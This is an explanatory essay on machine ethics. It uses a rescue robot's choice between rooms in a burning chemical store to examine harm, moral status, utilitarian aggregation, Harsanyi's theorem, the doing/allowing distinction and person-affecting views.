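# Harm, moral status and trade-offs between individuals in the decisions of autonomous machines in dangerous settings

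## The choice a machine faces when someone will be hurt whatever it does

Machine ethics is the study of how autonomous machines ought to behave and how engineers can build them to do so. Part of it concerns emergencies in which every available action, including doing nothing, leaves somebody injured or dead. Most writing on such emergencies is about self-driving cars, but the same problem arises for software that ranks casualties for treatment, military robots and machines sent into industrial accidents. Robots already patrol places where such accidents could happen. The University of Bern's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026) describes the ANYmal, a dog-like robot that inspects gas and chemical plants.

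Suppose a rescue robot enters a burning chemical store and has time to reach only one room. Ana is in Room A, where the robot has a 90% chance of saving her. Ben and Carla are in Room B, where it has a 60% chance of saving both and a 40% chance of saving neither. Anyone the robot does not save dies. A site dog is lying in the way to Room B. The robot will kill the dog if it goes there; otherwise the dog will survive.

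| The robot's action | Chance | Who lives | Who dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to Room A | 90% | Ana, the dog | Ben, Carla |
| Goes to Room A | 10% | The dog | Ana, Ben, Carla |
| Goes to Room B | 60% | Ben, Carla | Ana, the dog |
| Goes to Room B | 40% | Nobody | Ana, Ben, Carla, the dog |
| Does nothing | 100% | The dog | Ana, Ben, Carla |

At least one person dies in every row. Doing nothing gives no person a chance of survival, so the choice is between a higher chance of saving one person and a lower chance of saving two. The dog dies if the machine tries to save two.

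### Basic terms

An autonomous machine is one that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. In *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, Tasioulas cites a UNESCO report that similarly defines a robot's autonomy as its ability to act on its surroundings by its own decisions, without direct external control. Autonomy in this sense doesn't require consciousness or moral responsibility, so a robot that picks a room by comparing two numbers is autonomous. A dangerous setting is a place where people risk serious injury whatever the machine does, such as a fire, a battlefield or a road.

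Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. To harm someone is to make them worse off, but accounts of harm disagree about what "worse off" is compared with, which can affect whether an act counts as harm.

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an animal, which has moral status if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering for its own sake, whatever the consequences for others. If the only reason to spare a site dog were that the night watchman is fond of it, the dog would have no moral status, and it would be spared only for the watchman's sake.

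Utilitarianism is the view that the right act produces the greatest total welfare, with each individual's welfare counted alike. A person-affecting view holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. A utilitarian and a defender of a person-affecting view could agree about which facts matter in the burning store, because everyone there already exists and any missing welfare is somebody's loss. But the person-affecting view alone does not settle how to compare a loss to Ana with losses to Ben and Carla. That comparison requires a position on aggregation, which means adding up different individuals' gains and losses to compare options.

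### Harm, standing and addition

The choice of room in the fire case involves at least three questions, and a person can answer each without committing to an answer on the others.

One question is what counts as harm. Suppose the robot goes to Room B and Ana dies. She is worse off than she would probably have been had it gone to Room A, but no worse off than if no robot had come to the fire, since she would have died anyway. Even in Room A, the robot might have failed to save her, because it had a 10% chance of failing, and nobody will ever know whether it would have. Whether the robot harmed her, merely failed to help her, or did neither depends on which comparison is the right one.

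Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from mid-twentieth-century science fiction, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Tasioulas objects that "injury" and "harm" are unclear, since they could mean setting back someone's interests or wronging them. A robot bodyguard that wounds an assassin while protecting an innocent person sets back the assassin's interests but may not wrong him. Tasioulas doubts that a complete ban on robots causing setbacks could be maintained. The burning store is a harder case because, whatever the robot does, at least one person comes to harm whom another action might have saved, so the law, read literally, forbids every option.

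Everyone agrees that Ana, Ben and Carla have moral status, but the dog's status is disputed, partly because people disagree about what having moral status involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on the utilitarian approach, a being has moral status if its interests are included in the calculation of which act is best. On the non-utilitarian approach, there are reasons to act for the being's sake that come before that calculation and can conflict with it. A difference in what two beings stand to lose does not prove a difference in status. If a person would lose far more by dying than a rabbit would, there is stronger reason to save the person even if both have the same moral status.

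The remaining question is whether losses to different people add up. Death would be equally bad for Ana, Ben and Carla, but nobody in Room B suffers two deaths. Someone who adds the losses together finds more at stake in Room B than in Room A. Without addition, the three people have to be compared one at a time, and the difference between Ana's 90% and Ben's 60% begins to seem important. The same question arises for the dog, since one can hold that it counts for its own sake and still deny that its death and Ana's together could outweigh the deaths of two people.

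### A rule fixed in advance

A firefighter at the door of the store would face all of this too. Using a machine changes when the decision is made, how many times it applies and how exactly somebody has to state it.

Schäffner (2020), in *Between Real World and Thought Experiment*, compared three decision-makers: a human driver about to crash, the imaginary bystander in a trolley case (a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one), and the people who program a self-driving car for collisions. The driver reacts to particular people in the road within a fraction of a second and with little information, and others may excuse a bad choice for those reasons. The programmers have none of these excuses. They decide collectively, with time to deliberate, long before any crash and about victims they cannot identify, and their decision applies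 to every car running the software. Schäffner concludes that the driver and the bystander are both only limited guides to the programmers' problem.

Schäffner assumes that people write explicit principles into the software. Many machines instead learn their behaviour from data, and people may be unable to find an explicit rule in the trained system. The people who choose the data and the training goal still decide, before any emergency begins, how the machine will tend to act, whether or not they see it as a decision.

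People may judge a standing rule differently from a single decision. In a thousand fires exactly like this one, robots that always go to Room A would save about 900 people, and about 100 fires would have no survivors. Robots that always go to Room B would save about 1,200 people, but about 400 fires would have no survivors, and a thousand dogs would die. A worker who has not yet started the shift and is equally likely to end up in any of the three positions has a 30% chance of survival under the Room A rule (a third of 90%) and a 40% chance under the Room B rule (two thirds of 60%). Asked the day before, Ana might well vote for Room B. But once the fire has started and she is alone in Room A, she has no chance of survival under that rule, compared with 90% under the Room A rule.

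Philosophers distinguish judging a choice *ex ante*, by the chances people had beforehand, from judging it *ex post*, by what happened to them. In the example, "beforehand" seems ambiguous, because judging Ana's chances the day before the fire and judging them the minute after it starts lead to opposite conclusions. The agreement among workers could also fail. If Ana's job always puts her alone in Room A, she never had a 40% chance under the Room B rule and has no self-interested reason to accept it.

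In 1996 Frances Kamm, a philosopher known for her work on trolley cases, described such a choice. Nyholm (2023) recalls her example in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. Somebody must program a driverless ambulance either to get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even when this means hitting pedestrians, or never to hit pedestrians for the sake of speed. Kamm asked whether anything could justify the first program. No driver decides to run anyone over, and the program may save more people than it kills, but whoever installs it knows roughly what it will do.

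Repetition also has an effect that Schäffner describes as accumulation. When two identically programmed cars are in the same collision, their responses interact in ways the programmers may not have foreseen. Similarly, if a second robot arrives at the burning store with the same software and the same instruction to go to Room B, both robots go there and Ana burns to death, even though one of them could have rescued her.

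Some doubt that anyone should write such rules. Schäffner quotes the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the federal transport ministry, which held in 2017 that genuine dilemmas between one life and another depend too much on the actual situation to be standardised, or to be programmed in an ethically unquestionable way. The commission may be right that no program for these cases would be ethically unquestionable. But designers still have to deal with them, because a robot with no instruction for such a case will still move or stay where it is as a result of how someone built it.

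Exactness is perhaps the hardest demand to meet. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz tries to repair a simple rule of the form "in situation S, do A". If A is sometimes wrong, the designer can add a list of forbidden actions for the robot to check before moving. The robot might then stand still, which can be just as bad, so the designer adds standing still to the list for situations where inaction is unacceptable. The robot picks the best of the remaining actions. In the burning store, however, it can only go to Room A, go to Room B or do nothing. Each option leaves someone to die, so if that is forbidden, all three are on the list. The robot then has no action to pick and stands still, even though the list forbids it.

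If the designer lets the robot fall back on the action that scores highest on its ordinary measure of success, the choice may have nothing to do with how badly anyone gets hurt, as Scheutz points out. The designer can add moral costs to the score, but must then decide how they combine with the other costs. Scheutz imagines a robot that finds a severely wounded person. With one set of energy costs, it carries the person to hospital. With another set and the same moral values, it calls for help and waits. Intuitively, energy costs should not decide this. Making moral costs always outweigh the others is a further decision, and some philosophers would reject scoring altogether because they think certain rights hold whatever the total.

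A robot also needs exact instructions. A fire chief can tell a crew to "use judgement about the odds", but for a robot someone must set the percentage at which it turns from Room B to Room A, and how much a broken leg counts against a small chance of death. Hölzer (2025), reviewing Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* in *Enter Technico*, objects that its narrow focus overlooks what moral significance probabilities have in an assessment made beforehand and how to weigh injuries of different severity, both of which legislation would have to address. The robot's information is uncertain too. Hölzer notes that current vehicle systems cannot always tell how many people are in front of them, and Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* describes a car's choice as one made where several probability distributions overlap. A robot in smoke would have only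 an estimate that two people are in Room B and an estimate of its chance of reaching them. It may also meet a situation its programming doesn't cover, and an industrial robot's system often crashes when that happens, according to Sebastiano Panichella, who tests such machines at the University of Bern.

### What could count as evidence

The fire case is an example of argument from cases, in which one describes a situation, varies one detail, and sees which principle explains the change in judgement. The method's weakness is that the description leaves things out. Nyholm and Smids, in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, criticised the comparison between programmed cars and trolley cases, and Nyholm's later chapter explains why. Outcomes in trolley cases are certain, while real traffic involves risk. Trolley cases also set aside legal and moral responsibility, and tend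 to make everyone equally innocent. The fire case does include risk, but its percentages are simply given, and it would look different if Ben had started the fire by smoking next to the solvents. Others object to the whole exercise. Nyholm reports that the novelist Dorothy Allison responded to a similar puzzle about a lifeboat by asking why nobody had provided more lifeboats. One could fairly ask the store's owner why there was only one robot, but the answer would not help the robot decide what to do.

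The philosopher Geoff Keeling, whose defence of such cases Nyholm also discusses, compares them to the ideal gas law, which is useful even though it describes no actual gas exactly. This defence seems reasonable, provided that nobody mistakes an idealised case for a forecast. A case can show what a principle implies, but it can't be used to establish the 60% figure.

Formal models replace words like "harm" with definitions precise enough for a proof or a program. This reveals contradictions that are easy to miss in ordinary language, but a theorem about harm is only as good as the definition it uses. Trials with robots show whether a machine can apply a rule in time and with the sensors it has, but not whether the rule is a good one.

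Studies of how people choose, and more recently of how language models choose, do not establish how a machine should choose. Hölzer warns that survey data may show how people judge but not what they are justified in judging, and that inferring the second directly from the first derives an "ought" from an "is". Records of machines in service can correct guesses about which accidents happen and who gets hurt. The law settles what a manufacturer may sell and who pays after an accident, though Tasioulas observes that legal standards, including human rights law, do not cover every ethical consideration that bears on these machines.

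Nyholm recommends combining methods, and the fire case shows why this is necessary. Suppose that nine in ten people would send the robot to Room B, that it gets there in trials as often as its makers promised, and that the law permits the rule. Ana could accept all of this and still say that the robot should have come for her. Answering her requires a moral argument about harm, moral status or whether harms to different people can be added together. That argument also depends on the trial results, because if the true chance of reaching Room B is 20% rather than 60%, going there would save fewer people on average than stopping for Ana.

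## Utilitarianism: harm as lost welfare, and whether causing it is worse than allowing it

Ana's complaint was that the robot should have come for her. A utilitarian would reply that her death was as bad as anyone else's and went into the calculation along with Ben's and Carla's. The calculation is exact enough for an engineer to program, which may be part of its appeal. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) reviews 60 papers on ethical principles in computer science. It lists 22 works under utilitarianism, including John Stuart Mill's from 1863, and two under "do no harm". It suggests that researchers use utilitarianism more because it is better known.

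### From welfare to a choice of room

A designer who follows the theory lists the outcomes each action could have, gives every person a number for how well their life goes in each outcome, and adds the numbers up. The robot cannot know which outcome will follow, so the designer multiplies each sum by its probability and adds the results for each action. The right action is the one with the highest score:

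V(a) = Σₒ p(o | a) × Σᵢ wᵢ(o)

V(a) is the score of action a, p(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the robot does a, and wᵢ(o) is person i's welfare in that outcome. Working out each person's expected welfare first and then adding across people gives the same total, so a utilitarian will rank the rooms the same way whether they start from people's chances or from the possible outcomes.

If we leave the dog aside, the crudest measure of welfare gives 1 to a survivor and 0 to someone who dies. Doing nothing then scores 0, Room A scores 0.9 and Room B scores 1.2 (0.6 × 2), so the robot goes to Room B.

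But suppose Ana has 50 years left to live, and Ben and Carla have 15 each. Measured in expected years of life, Room A scores 45 (0.9 × 50) and Room B scores 18 (0.6 × 30), so the robot goes to Ana. Better odds in Room B would not change this, because even a certain rescue of both people there would save only 30 years. At the original odds, the robot goes to Ana as long as she has more than 20 years left. Utilitarianism adds up welfare rather than counting people, so despite its reputation for saving the greater number, it requires leaving two people to die if one other person stands to lose enough.

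Years are only a proxy for welfare too. A utilitarian would want to know how good the years would be, and whether Ben has children who depend on him. A robot in smoke doesn't know these things. It may not even have an estimate of anyone's age, and some legal rules would forbid it to use one. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, point out that nobody expects even a well-trained rescue dog to judge whether to save the person with the better chance of surviving the emergency or the one with more years to live afterwards. A trainer could perhaps teach a dog a substitute rule, such as children before adults. Hutler and colleagues doubt that current robots have a better sense of what matters morally than dogs have. A designer who tells a robot to count survivors is also choosing a substitute rule, which in this example sends the robot to a different room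 than counting years would.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took for granted that welfare adds up across people, according to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025). The economist John Harsanyi offered an argument for this assumption in 1955, which begins with how a single person weighs risks.

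To measure how good it would be for Ben to survive but lose a leg, we can give full recovery the number 1 and death the number 0. We then find the gamble between the two that would be exactly as good for him as losing the leg for certain. If it is an 80% chance of recovery and a 20% chance of death, losing the leg gets 0.8. Such numbers are called utilities. According to expected utility theory, one prospect is better than another exactly when its average utility, weighted by probability, is higher.

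The theory follows from four conditions. Any two prospects must be comparable. If one is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, the first must be at least as good as the third. Mixing the same extra possibility into two prospects, in the same proportion, must not change which is better (independence). Finally, no outcome may be so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.

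Harsanyi assumed that both what is good for each individual and what is good overall meet these conditions. He also assumed a principle now known as ex ante Pareto: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. From these assumptions he proved that the overall value of a prospect is a sum of the individuals' utilities, each measured on a suitable scale.

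A coin toss shows where the addition comes from. Imagine one prospect in which the toss decides whether Ana and Ben both live or both die, and another in which it decides which one of them lives. Each has a 50% chance of living in either prospect, so the two prospects are equally good for Ana and equally good for Ben. By ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall. Expected utility theory then gives

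½V(both live) + ½V(neither lives) = ½V(only Ana lives) + ½V(only Ben lives)

If we assign a value of 0 to the outcome in which neither Ana nor Ben lives, the value of saving both equals the value of saving Ana plus the value of saving Ben. This result doesn't depend on assuming that lives add up. To put Ana and Ben on the same scale, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which it makes no difference who has which level of well-being.

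The step that uses ex ante Pareto is easy to reject. Someone who thinks it especially bad for a fire to have no survivors will prefer the toss that is certain to leave one person alive, while someone who cares about equality for its own sake may prefer the toss that gives Ana and Ben the same fate. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that the person who cares about equality has a principled reason to reject the assumption. However, *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the Pareto principle still produce a rule close to the utilitarian one of adding up welfare.

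In 1967 another economist, Peter Diamond, challenged the use of independence for judging what is good overall. If each room holds one person, with the same odds of rescue and the same number of years to live, saving either would be equally good. On Harsanyi's assumptions, a robot that tosses a coin then does as well as one that always goes to Room A. Many people would think the coin better, since it gives the person in Room B a chance. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that dying after a fair toss is a different and less bad outcome than dying without having had a chance. This makes preferring the coin consistent with the theorem, but the designer then has to put a number on the value of a fair chance, and it isn't clear what that number would be based on.

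The best-known objection, made by Amartya Sen and later John Weymark, is that even if all of Harsanyi's assumptions hold, utilities derived from gambles may not measure well-being, so their sum may not be what utilitarians meant. Suppose Ana has 25 years left and well-being is measured in years. Room A then scores 22.5 (0.9 × 25) and Room B 18 (1.2 × 15). But perhaps ten years for certain is better for someone than an even chance of twenty years or none. If utility is the square root of the years, to reflect this, Room A scores 4.5 (0.9 × 5) and Room B about 4.65 (1.2 × 3.87), so the robot chooses Room B instead. Harsanyi's theorem permits either sum. The square-root version gives extra weight to gains for people with less, a view philosophers call prioritarianism.

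Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that the theorem also needs the premise that one prospect is better for someone than another exactly when it gives them more expected well-being. On this premise, an even chance of doubling their well-being or losing all of it is just as good for a person as keeping what they have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit that the premise looks implausible at first, but they support it indirectly by arguing that risk neutrality is the most symmetrical attitude for everyone to share. That seems a weak basis for deciding which room to send a robot to.

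Greaves defends Harsanyi differently. She argues that before decision theory, saying one person had twice as much well-being as another had no exact meaning, just as a box "twice the size" of another could have twice the height or twice the volume. In her view, Harsanyi chose one way of making it exact and did not confuse two different quantities. She may be right about the word "well-being", but the designer still has to choose a curve. The theorem shows that this choice governs both risk and comparisons between people, so on Harsanyi's assumptions a designer who is cautious about risks to one person's well-being must also give priority to the worse off.

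### Harm without a weight of its own

The formula includes each person's welfare and each probability, but not how a loss came about. If the robot breaks Ben's wrist while dragging him from the rubble, he loses as much welfare as if the robot had let a falling beam break it, so utilitarianism counts the two as equally bad. It also counts a harm and a missed benefit of the same size as equally bad, so if a robot can cure Carla's pain only by causing Ben a slightly smaller pain, it ought to do so.

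The theory also does not need a line below which a person counts as harmed, such as the default utility that some formal models use. Adding ten points to Ana's welfare in every outcome raises the score of every action by ten and leaves their ranking unchanged. A utilitarian's choice between actions does not depend on the concept of harm, though the word can still be useful.

Hutler and colleagues contrast this with the principle of nonmaleficence, familiar in medicine as "do no harm". On their account, the principle treats each human being as an independent entity, an idea related to the separateness of persons, and forbids killing one person to save five. It also gives more weight to harm an agent causes directly than to harm the agent allows. They take it as a minimum standard for robots in healthcare, in which they include search and rescue.

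### The transplant case and the fire door

Much of the case against utilitarianism rests on a thought experiment about a surgeon with five patients who will die without new organs. The surgeon can save all five by killing a healthy visitor whose tissue matches. If all six people have about the same welfare to lose, killing the visitor causes the smaller total loss, but almost everyone thinks it would be monstrous.

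A variant of the fire case raises the same problem for a robot. Ben and Carla cannot leave Room B, and smoke will kill them unless the robot shuts a fire door. Ana is walking out through the corridor and will be safe within a minute if the door stays open. If the robot shuts it, she will be trapped and die. If everyone has the same number of years left and these outcomes are certain, the utilitarian sum is two lives against one, so the robot should shut the door. In the original case, the robot went to Room B and Ana died in a fire she could not have escaped by herself, but here she would have lived if no robot had come.

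Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compared the driver of the tram in the trolley case with a judge who can frame an innocent man and have him executed to stop a riot that will kill five people. Foot thought that the driver may steer towards the one person but the judge may not frame the man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives her explanation that the driver will kill somebody either way and should kill one person rather than five, whereas the judge must choose between killing one person and allowing five to die. The surgeon is in the judge's position, and the robot at the fire door apparently is too.

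Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged this explanation by replacing the driver with a bystander at a switch. Like the judge, the bystander would kill no one by doing nothing, but most people still think that turning the tram is permissible. If they are right, it is sometimes permissible to kill one person to prevent more deaths, and shutting the door may be such a case. The surgeon needs the visitor's body, whereas Ana's death does nothing for Ben and Carla, who would be just as safe if the corridor were empty. Someone who condemns the surgeon for using a person as a means could therefore still shut the door.

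Thomson changed her mind in 2008, arguing that few bystanders would turn the tram onto themselves if they could, and that people who would not sacrifice themselves have no right to sacrifice a stranger. William FitzPatrick replied that morality cannot demand such self-sacrifice but still gives strong reasons to limit the number of deaths. Thomson's argument becomes odd when applied to a robot, which has no life of its own to protect. If the robot could block the smoke by burning up in the doorway, it obviously should. If it can't, it isn't refusing to sacrifice itself, and Thomson's comparison would have to be about the people who sent it.

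Frances Kamm, whose driverless ambulance example appeared earlier, offers a test that avoids some of these difficulties, in which there are five people on each track. If doing harm were no worse than allowing it, the bystander would have no reason to prefer leaving the tram alone, but it seems clear that nobody may turn it from one group to the other. Similarly, suppose Carla has already escaped and shutting the door would save Ben but kill Ana. With equal years at stake, a utilitarian would be indifferent between shutting the door and leaving it open, but I think most people would not be.

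### Telling doing from allowing

A designer who wants a robot to respect the distinction must define it, and the obvious definitions fail. Under one test, an agent merely allows a harm if the victim would have suffered it anyway had the agent not been there. This gives the expected answers for Ana, who without the robot would die in the original case and survive in the door case. Frances Howard-Snyder's counterexample is a Gestapo officer who tortures someone to death while a colleague stands ready to do the same. The victim would have died anyway, yet the officer plainly killed him. Identical robots would produce such cases routinely. If a second robot with the same software is waiting to shut the door, Ana would have died without the first, so the test implies that the first robot merely allowed her death, even though it shut her in.

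Jonathan Bennett proposed that an agent's conduct counts as doing harm if most of the ways it could have behaved would not have led to the death, and as allowing harm if most would have. A machine with a finite list of actions could apply this test, but the result would depend on how an engineer wrote the list. If the list is "shut the door", "wait" and "call for help", shutting the door counts as doing harm, because Ana survives under the other two. If the engineer splits the first entry into "shut the door slowly", "shut it at normal speed" and "shut it fast", three of the five actions lead to her death, so the same movement counts as allowing harm.

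Removing a protection is even harder to classify. Suppose the fire door closes by itself and the robot has been holding it open for Ana. The robot lets go to help Ben and Carla, and the door shuts, leaving Ana to die behind it. Jeff McMahan holds that withdrawing protection counts as allowing harm only if the agent provided the protection and it either needs the agent's continued effort or has not yet begun to work. Letting go of the door meets this condition, but shutting a door that would have stayed open does not, although Ana dies in both cases. Other philosophers would classify both cases as doing harm, both as allowing it, or both as a third category.

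Even a clear definition would not explain why the distinction should matter. Warren Quinn answers that people's right against interference is stronger than their right to aid. He argued that if others were permitted to kill a person whenever they stood to gain more than the person lost, that person's body would in effect "belong to the human community". Howard-Snyder objects that this shows only that some rights must take priority, not why these rights should. Fiona Woollard tries to supply the reason by arguing that a body truly belongs to someone only if others may not impose harm on it and may not freely demand its use for their own needs. This explains why Ana can object to the door, but the protection against demands has little force when the agent is a robot, whose body is equipment.

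James Rachels tried to show that the distinction between causing harm and allowing it has no moral weight. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones intends to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Smith seems no worse than Jones, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan points out that this conclusion follows only if a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases can make no difference in any other. The distinction may still matter in other cases, even if it doesn't in this one.

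Utilitarians can also use psychology to question the distinction between harming and failing to help. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatments for a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the options in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they described the same options in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the certain result. If judgements about harming and failing to help come from the same sensitivity to wording, they may deserve little trust. Kamm replies with a case in which a driver is taking five healthy people to get an antidote before poisonous snakes reach the town. The driver can arrive in time only by running over a healthy person in the road. All six stand to lose a life they now have, so the wording cannot explain the judgement that the driver must not run the person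 over.

### How far the utilitarian replies succeed

Many utilitarians deny that their theory recommends killing the visitor, because transplants can fail, surgeons can misjudge, and people could find out about the killing. If people learned that they could be killed for their organs at a check-up, they would stay away from hospitals, and many more than five might die. A related reply applies the theory to rules instead of single acts. A rule against killing patients produces more welfare than a rule that lets surgeons kill whenever they expect a net gain, because surgeons would often be wrong about the gain.

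These replies fit robots better than surgeons. A surgeon might kill once and keep it secret, but robots run the same software in every building, and somebody will eventually read it or notice the pattern. In a thousand fires like the one with the door, shutting it every time would save 2,000 people and kill 1,000, a net gain of 1,000 lives over leaving it open. A robot following the Room B rule saves 1.2 people on average in the original fire, so if distrust kept robots out of about 830 such fires, it would cancel that gain. Workers might also wedge the doors open, which would kill people in fires with no robot.

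Whether distrust would do this much damage is an empirical question, and it might not. Workers who don't know where they will be could ask for robots that shut the door, just as they could favour the Room B rule, since it doubles their chance of survival from one third to two thirds. This also matters to some non-utilitarians, such as Charlotte Unruh, who has argued that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the conduct raises somebody's risk beforehand. A rule of shutting the door raises nobody's risk unless someone's job always puts them in that corridor.

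The replies also seem to give the wrong reason for condemning these acts. They imply that killing the visitor would be right if the surgeon could be certain of success and secrecy, and that trapping Ana is wrong only because of its effect on other people's confidence in robots. A utilitarian can consistently accept this and say that our horror at killing developed in a world where such certainty never occurs, but must then give up trying to agree with ordinary judgement. The appeal to trust is good advice for a manufacturer, but it does not explain what Ana herself would be complaining about.

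### When the one who does the harm is a machine

Existing robots do not understand that a death matters, and nobody can sensibly blame them. Whether the distinction between causing and allowing harm applies to them depends on what justifies it. Kamm observes that machines, like people, can violate a victim's moral status, so a prohibition based on that status should cover both. A prohibition based on the agent's own point of view may not cover machines, because a machine without experiences has no point of view. Quinn's argument about who has a say over Ana's body is based on the victim's status, so it still applies when a robot replaces the firefighter.

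On the usual view, someone violates a right only by breaching a duty. A robot has no duties, so it cannot violate the rights of a person it kills, any more than a landslide can. But the death seems to be more than bad luck when a company wrote the rule that made the robot shut the door. The duty can lie with the people who designed or deployed the robot, although it becomes harder to trace as the robot's behaviour departs from what they foresaw.

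A more troubling possibility is that delegating forbidden acts to a machine could make them permissible. In a variant of the trolley problem, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think pushing him is wrong. Suppose it is wrong only because the person pushing regards another human being as a tool. A robot has no such attitude, so its push would be permissible, and a person forbidden to push the man could get the same result by stationing a robot on the bridge.

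One way to block this is to base the robot's restrictions on the people it might harm, for example with a flat rule against killing civilians. Such a rule doesn't require the robot to have intentions, which is useful because people often can't tell from a trained system's output whether a death was a means to its goal or a side effect. Hutler and colleagues instead restrict the person who uses the robot. Under their Partnership Principle, a person may not hand a task to an autonomous robot without reasonable grounds to believe that it will keep to the person's own moral and legal obligations. So if a fire chief is not allowed to trap Ana, the chief is also not allowed to send a robot that will. They admit that the principle isn't self-evident and may not hold when little is at stake, as when a robot vacuum cleaner bumps somebody's toe.

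However, copying human rules exactly would sometimes make a robot too permissive. People need not give up their lives to save five strangers, and a soldier who kills an innocent person under extreme pressure may have an excuse. A robot has no life to lose and cannot panic, so neither consideration applies to it. A car's owner might want the car to put the owner first, as the owner is free to do, but a government that must value all citizens' lives equally has reason to refuse. Woollard argues in *The New Trolley Problem* that differences between driverless cars and human cases affect how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to cars. She thinks that for designers and users, the answer depends partly on norms and conventions that society has not yet settled.

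A manufacturer may also discover a fatal rule in robots already in service. Nathan Hanna discusses a poisoner who has put a lethal dose in a teapot and can still warn the person about to drink. Staying silent would let the earlier act become a killing without being a separate killing itself. Hanna thinks the poisoner must give the warning even if the same time could be spent saving five strangers from drowning, but may not run over an innocent person to deliver it. The manufacturer seems to be in a similar position. Its duty to send out a correction is stronger than an ordinary duty to rescue, because it would have caused the deaths.

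Some people would refuse to delegate lethal choices to machines because there might be nobody to hold responsible for them. An owner or insurer could still compensate Ana's family without being to blame. Being able to hold someone to account has value, but it seems perverse to accept more deaths so that there is someone to punish for them.

### Which harms are the robot's business

A rule against doing harm needs a boundary. Hutler and colleagues call this the robot's sphere of responsibility, meaning the harms that designers must program the robot to take into account. The term does not imply that anyone should blame the robot. A care robot that cannot climb stairs is not responsible for preventing a fall on the floor above, but it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it detects one. The boundary depends on the robot's task and abilities, and designers have to set it in advance.

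Whether an omission counts as a harm can depend on the robot's task. Hutler and colleagues argue that a surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside a patient has caused the resulting infection, because it had taken on the operation. Suppose the rescue robot has begun to carry Ana out when a new reading raises the chance of saving Ben and Carla to 80%. The expected number of lives saved in Room B is now 1.6, and a utilitarian would have the robot put Ana down and go there, if there is still time. But if carrying Ana out is a task the robot has begun, abandoning her may count as causing her death. A robot built only to inspect pipes, which passes her on its rounds, might have no duty beyond raising the alarm.

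The boundary also has to separate harms that are part of a legitimate task from those that are not. A surgical robot must treat the planned incision as acceptable and a nicked artery as a failure. For a rescue robot, bruising Ben's ribs while pulling him free is presumably acceptable too. Hutler and colleagues would let a robot stop a small child from swallowing an object but leave a competent adult free to take risks, so a worker who runs back into the fire for a laptop may fall outside the robot's sphere.

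They regard the permissible trade-offs as a political matter, which democratic institutions should decide much as they decide public health policy. Even a designer who fully accepts "do no harm" has to make some such decision. The principle requires the robot to keep the fire door open for Ana, but in the original fire the robot harms nobody directly by going to either room, so the principle gives no reason to choose one over the other.

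## Person-affecting ethics: an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone

The central claim of a person-affecting view is that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Philosophers call this the person-affecting restriction. It does not determine which room to choose in the burning store, because each option is worse for somebody. It begins to matter when a choice affects who will exist.

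### From Narveson to Parfit

The restriction arose from a dispute about having children. Critics used to object that utilitarianism would oblige people to have as many children as possible, provided the children's happiness exceeded their misery. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, replied that the critics had misread the theory. In Narveson's view, the classical principle is that anyone who exists should be as happy as possible, which implies nothing about how many people there should be. Narveson also held that whenever someone has a duty, it must be possible to say whose happiness is in question.

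Narveson imagines a country, Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise, because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the country. The average goes up, but no Fervian becomes happier. Narveson thought people commit the same fallacy when they argue for having a child on the ground that the child would raise the general happiness. Nobody else has gained, and the child has no earlier, less happy state to compare with the new one. Effects on other people can still be a good reason to have a child, as when a couple could know that their son would bring peace to the world.

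The example shows that an average can rise without anyone gaining. It doesn't refute the view of Narveson's opponents that a world with more happy people is better. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart admitted that he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings, and Narveson answered that this was a matter of taste. Smart could have replied that this answer assumes Narveson's conclusion. Decades later, Narveson still said the paper's main point was that utilitarianism commits its followers to making people happy but not to making happy people.

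The vocabulary comes from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. In *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976), he contrasted "impersonal" principles, such as that we ought to increase happiness, with "person-affecting" ones, such as that it is better to do what affects people for the better. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he condensed the person-affecting idea to the claim that what is bad must be bad for someone, and gave the best-known argument against it.

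### Whose welfare counts, and to whom an act must be justifiable

Philosophers now use "person-affecting" for two ideas that are easily confused. One is a limit on whose welfare counts. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, defines person-affecting views as those on which the moral importance of a person's welfare depends on when that person exists, or on whether they exist regardless of what we do. Such views treat some people as "extra", and their welfare does not matter in the same way as everyone else's.

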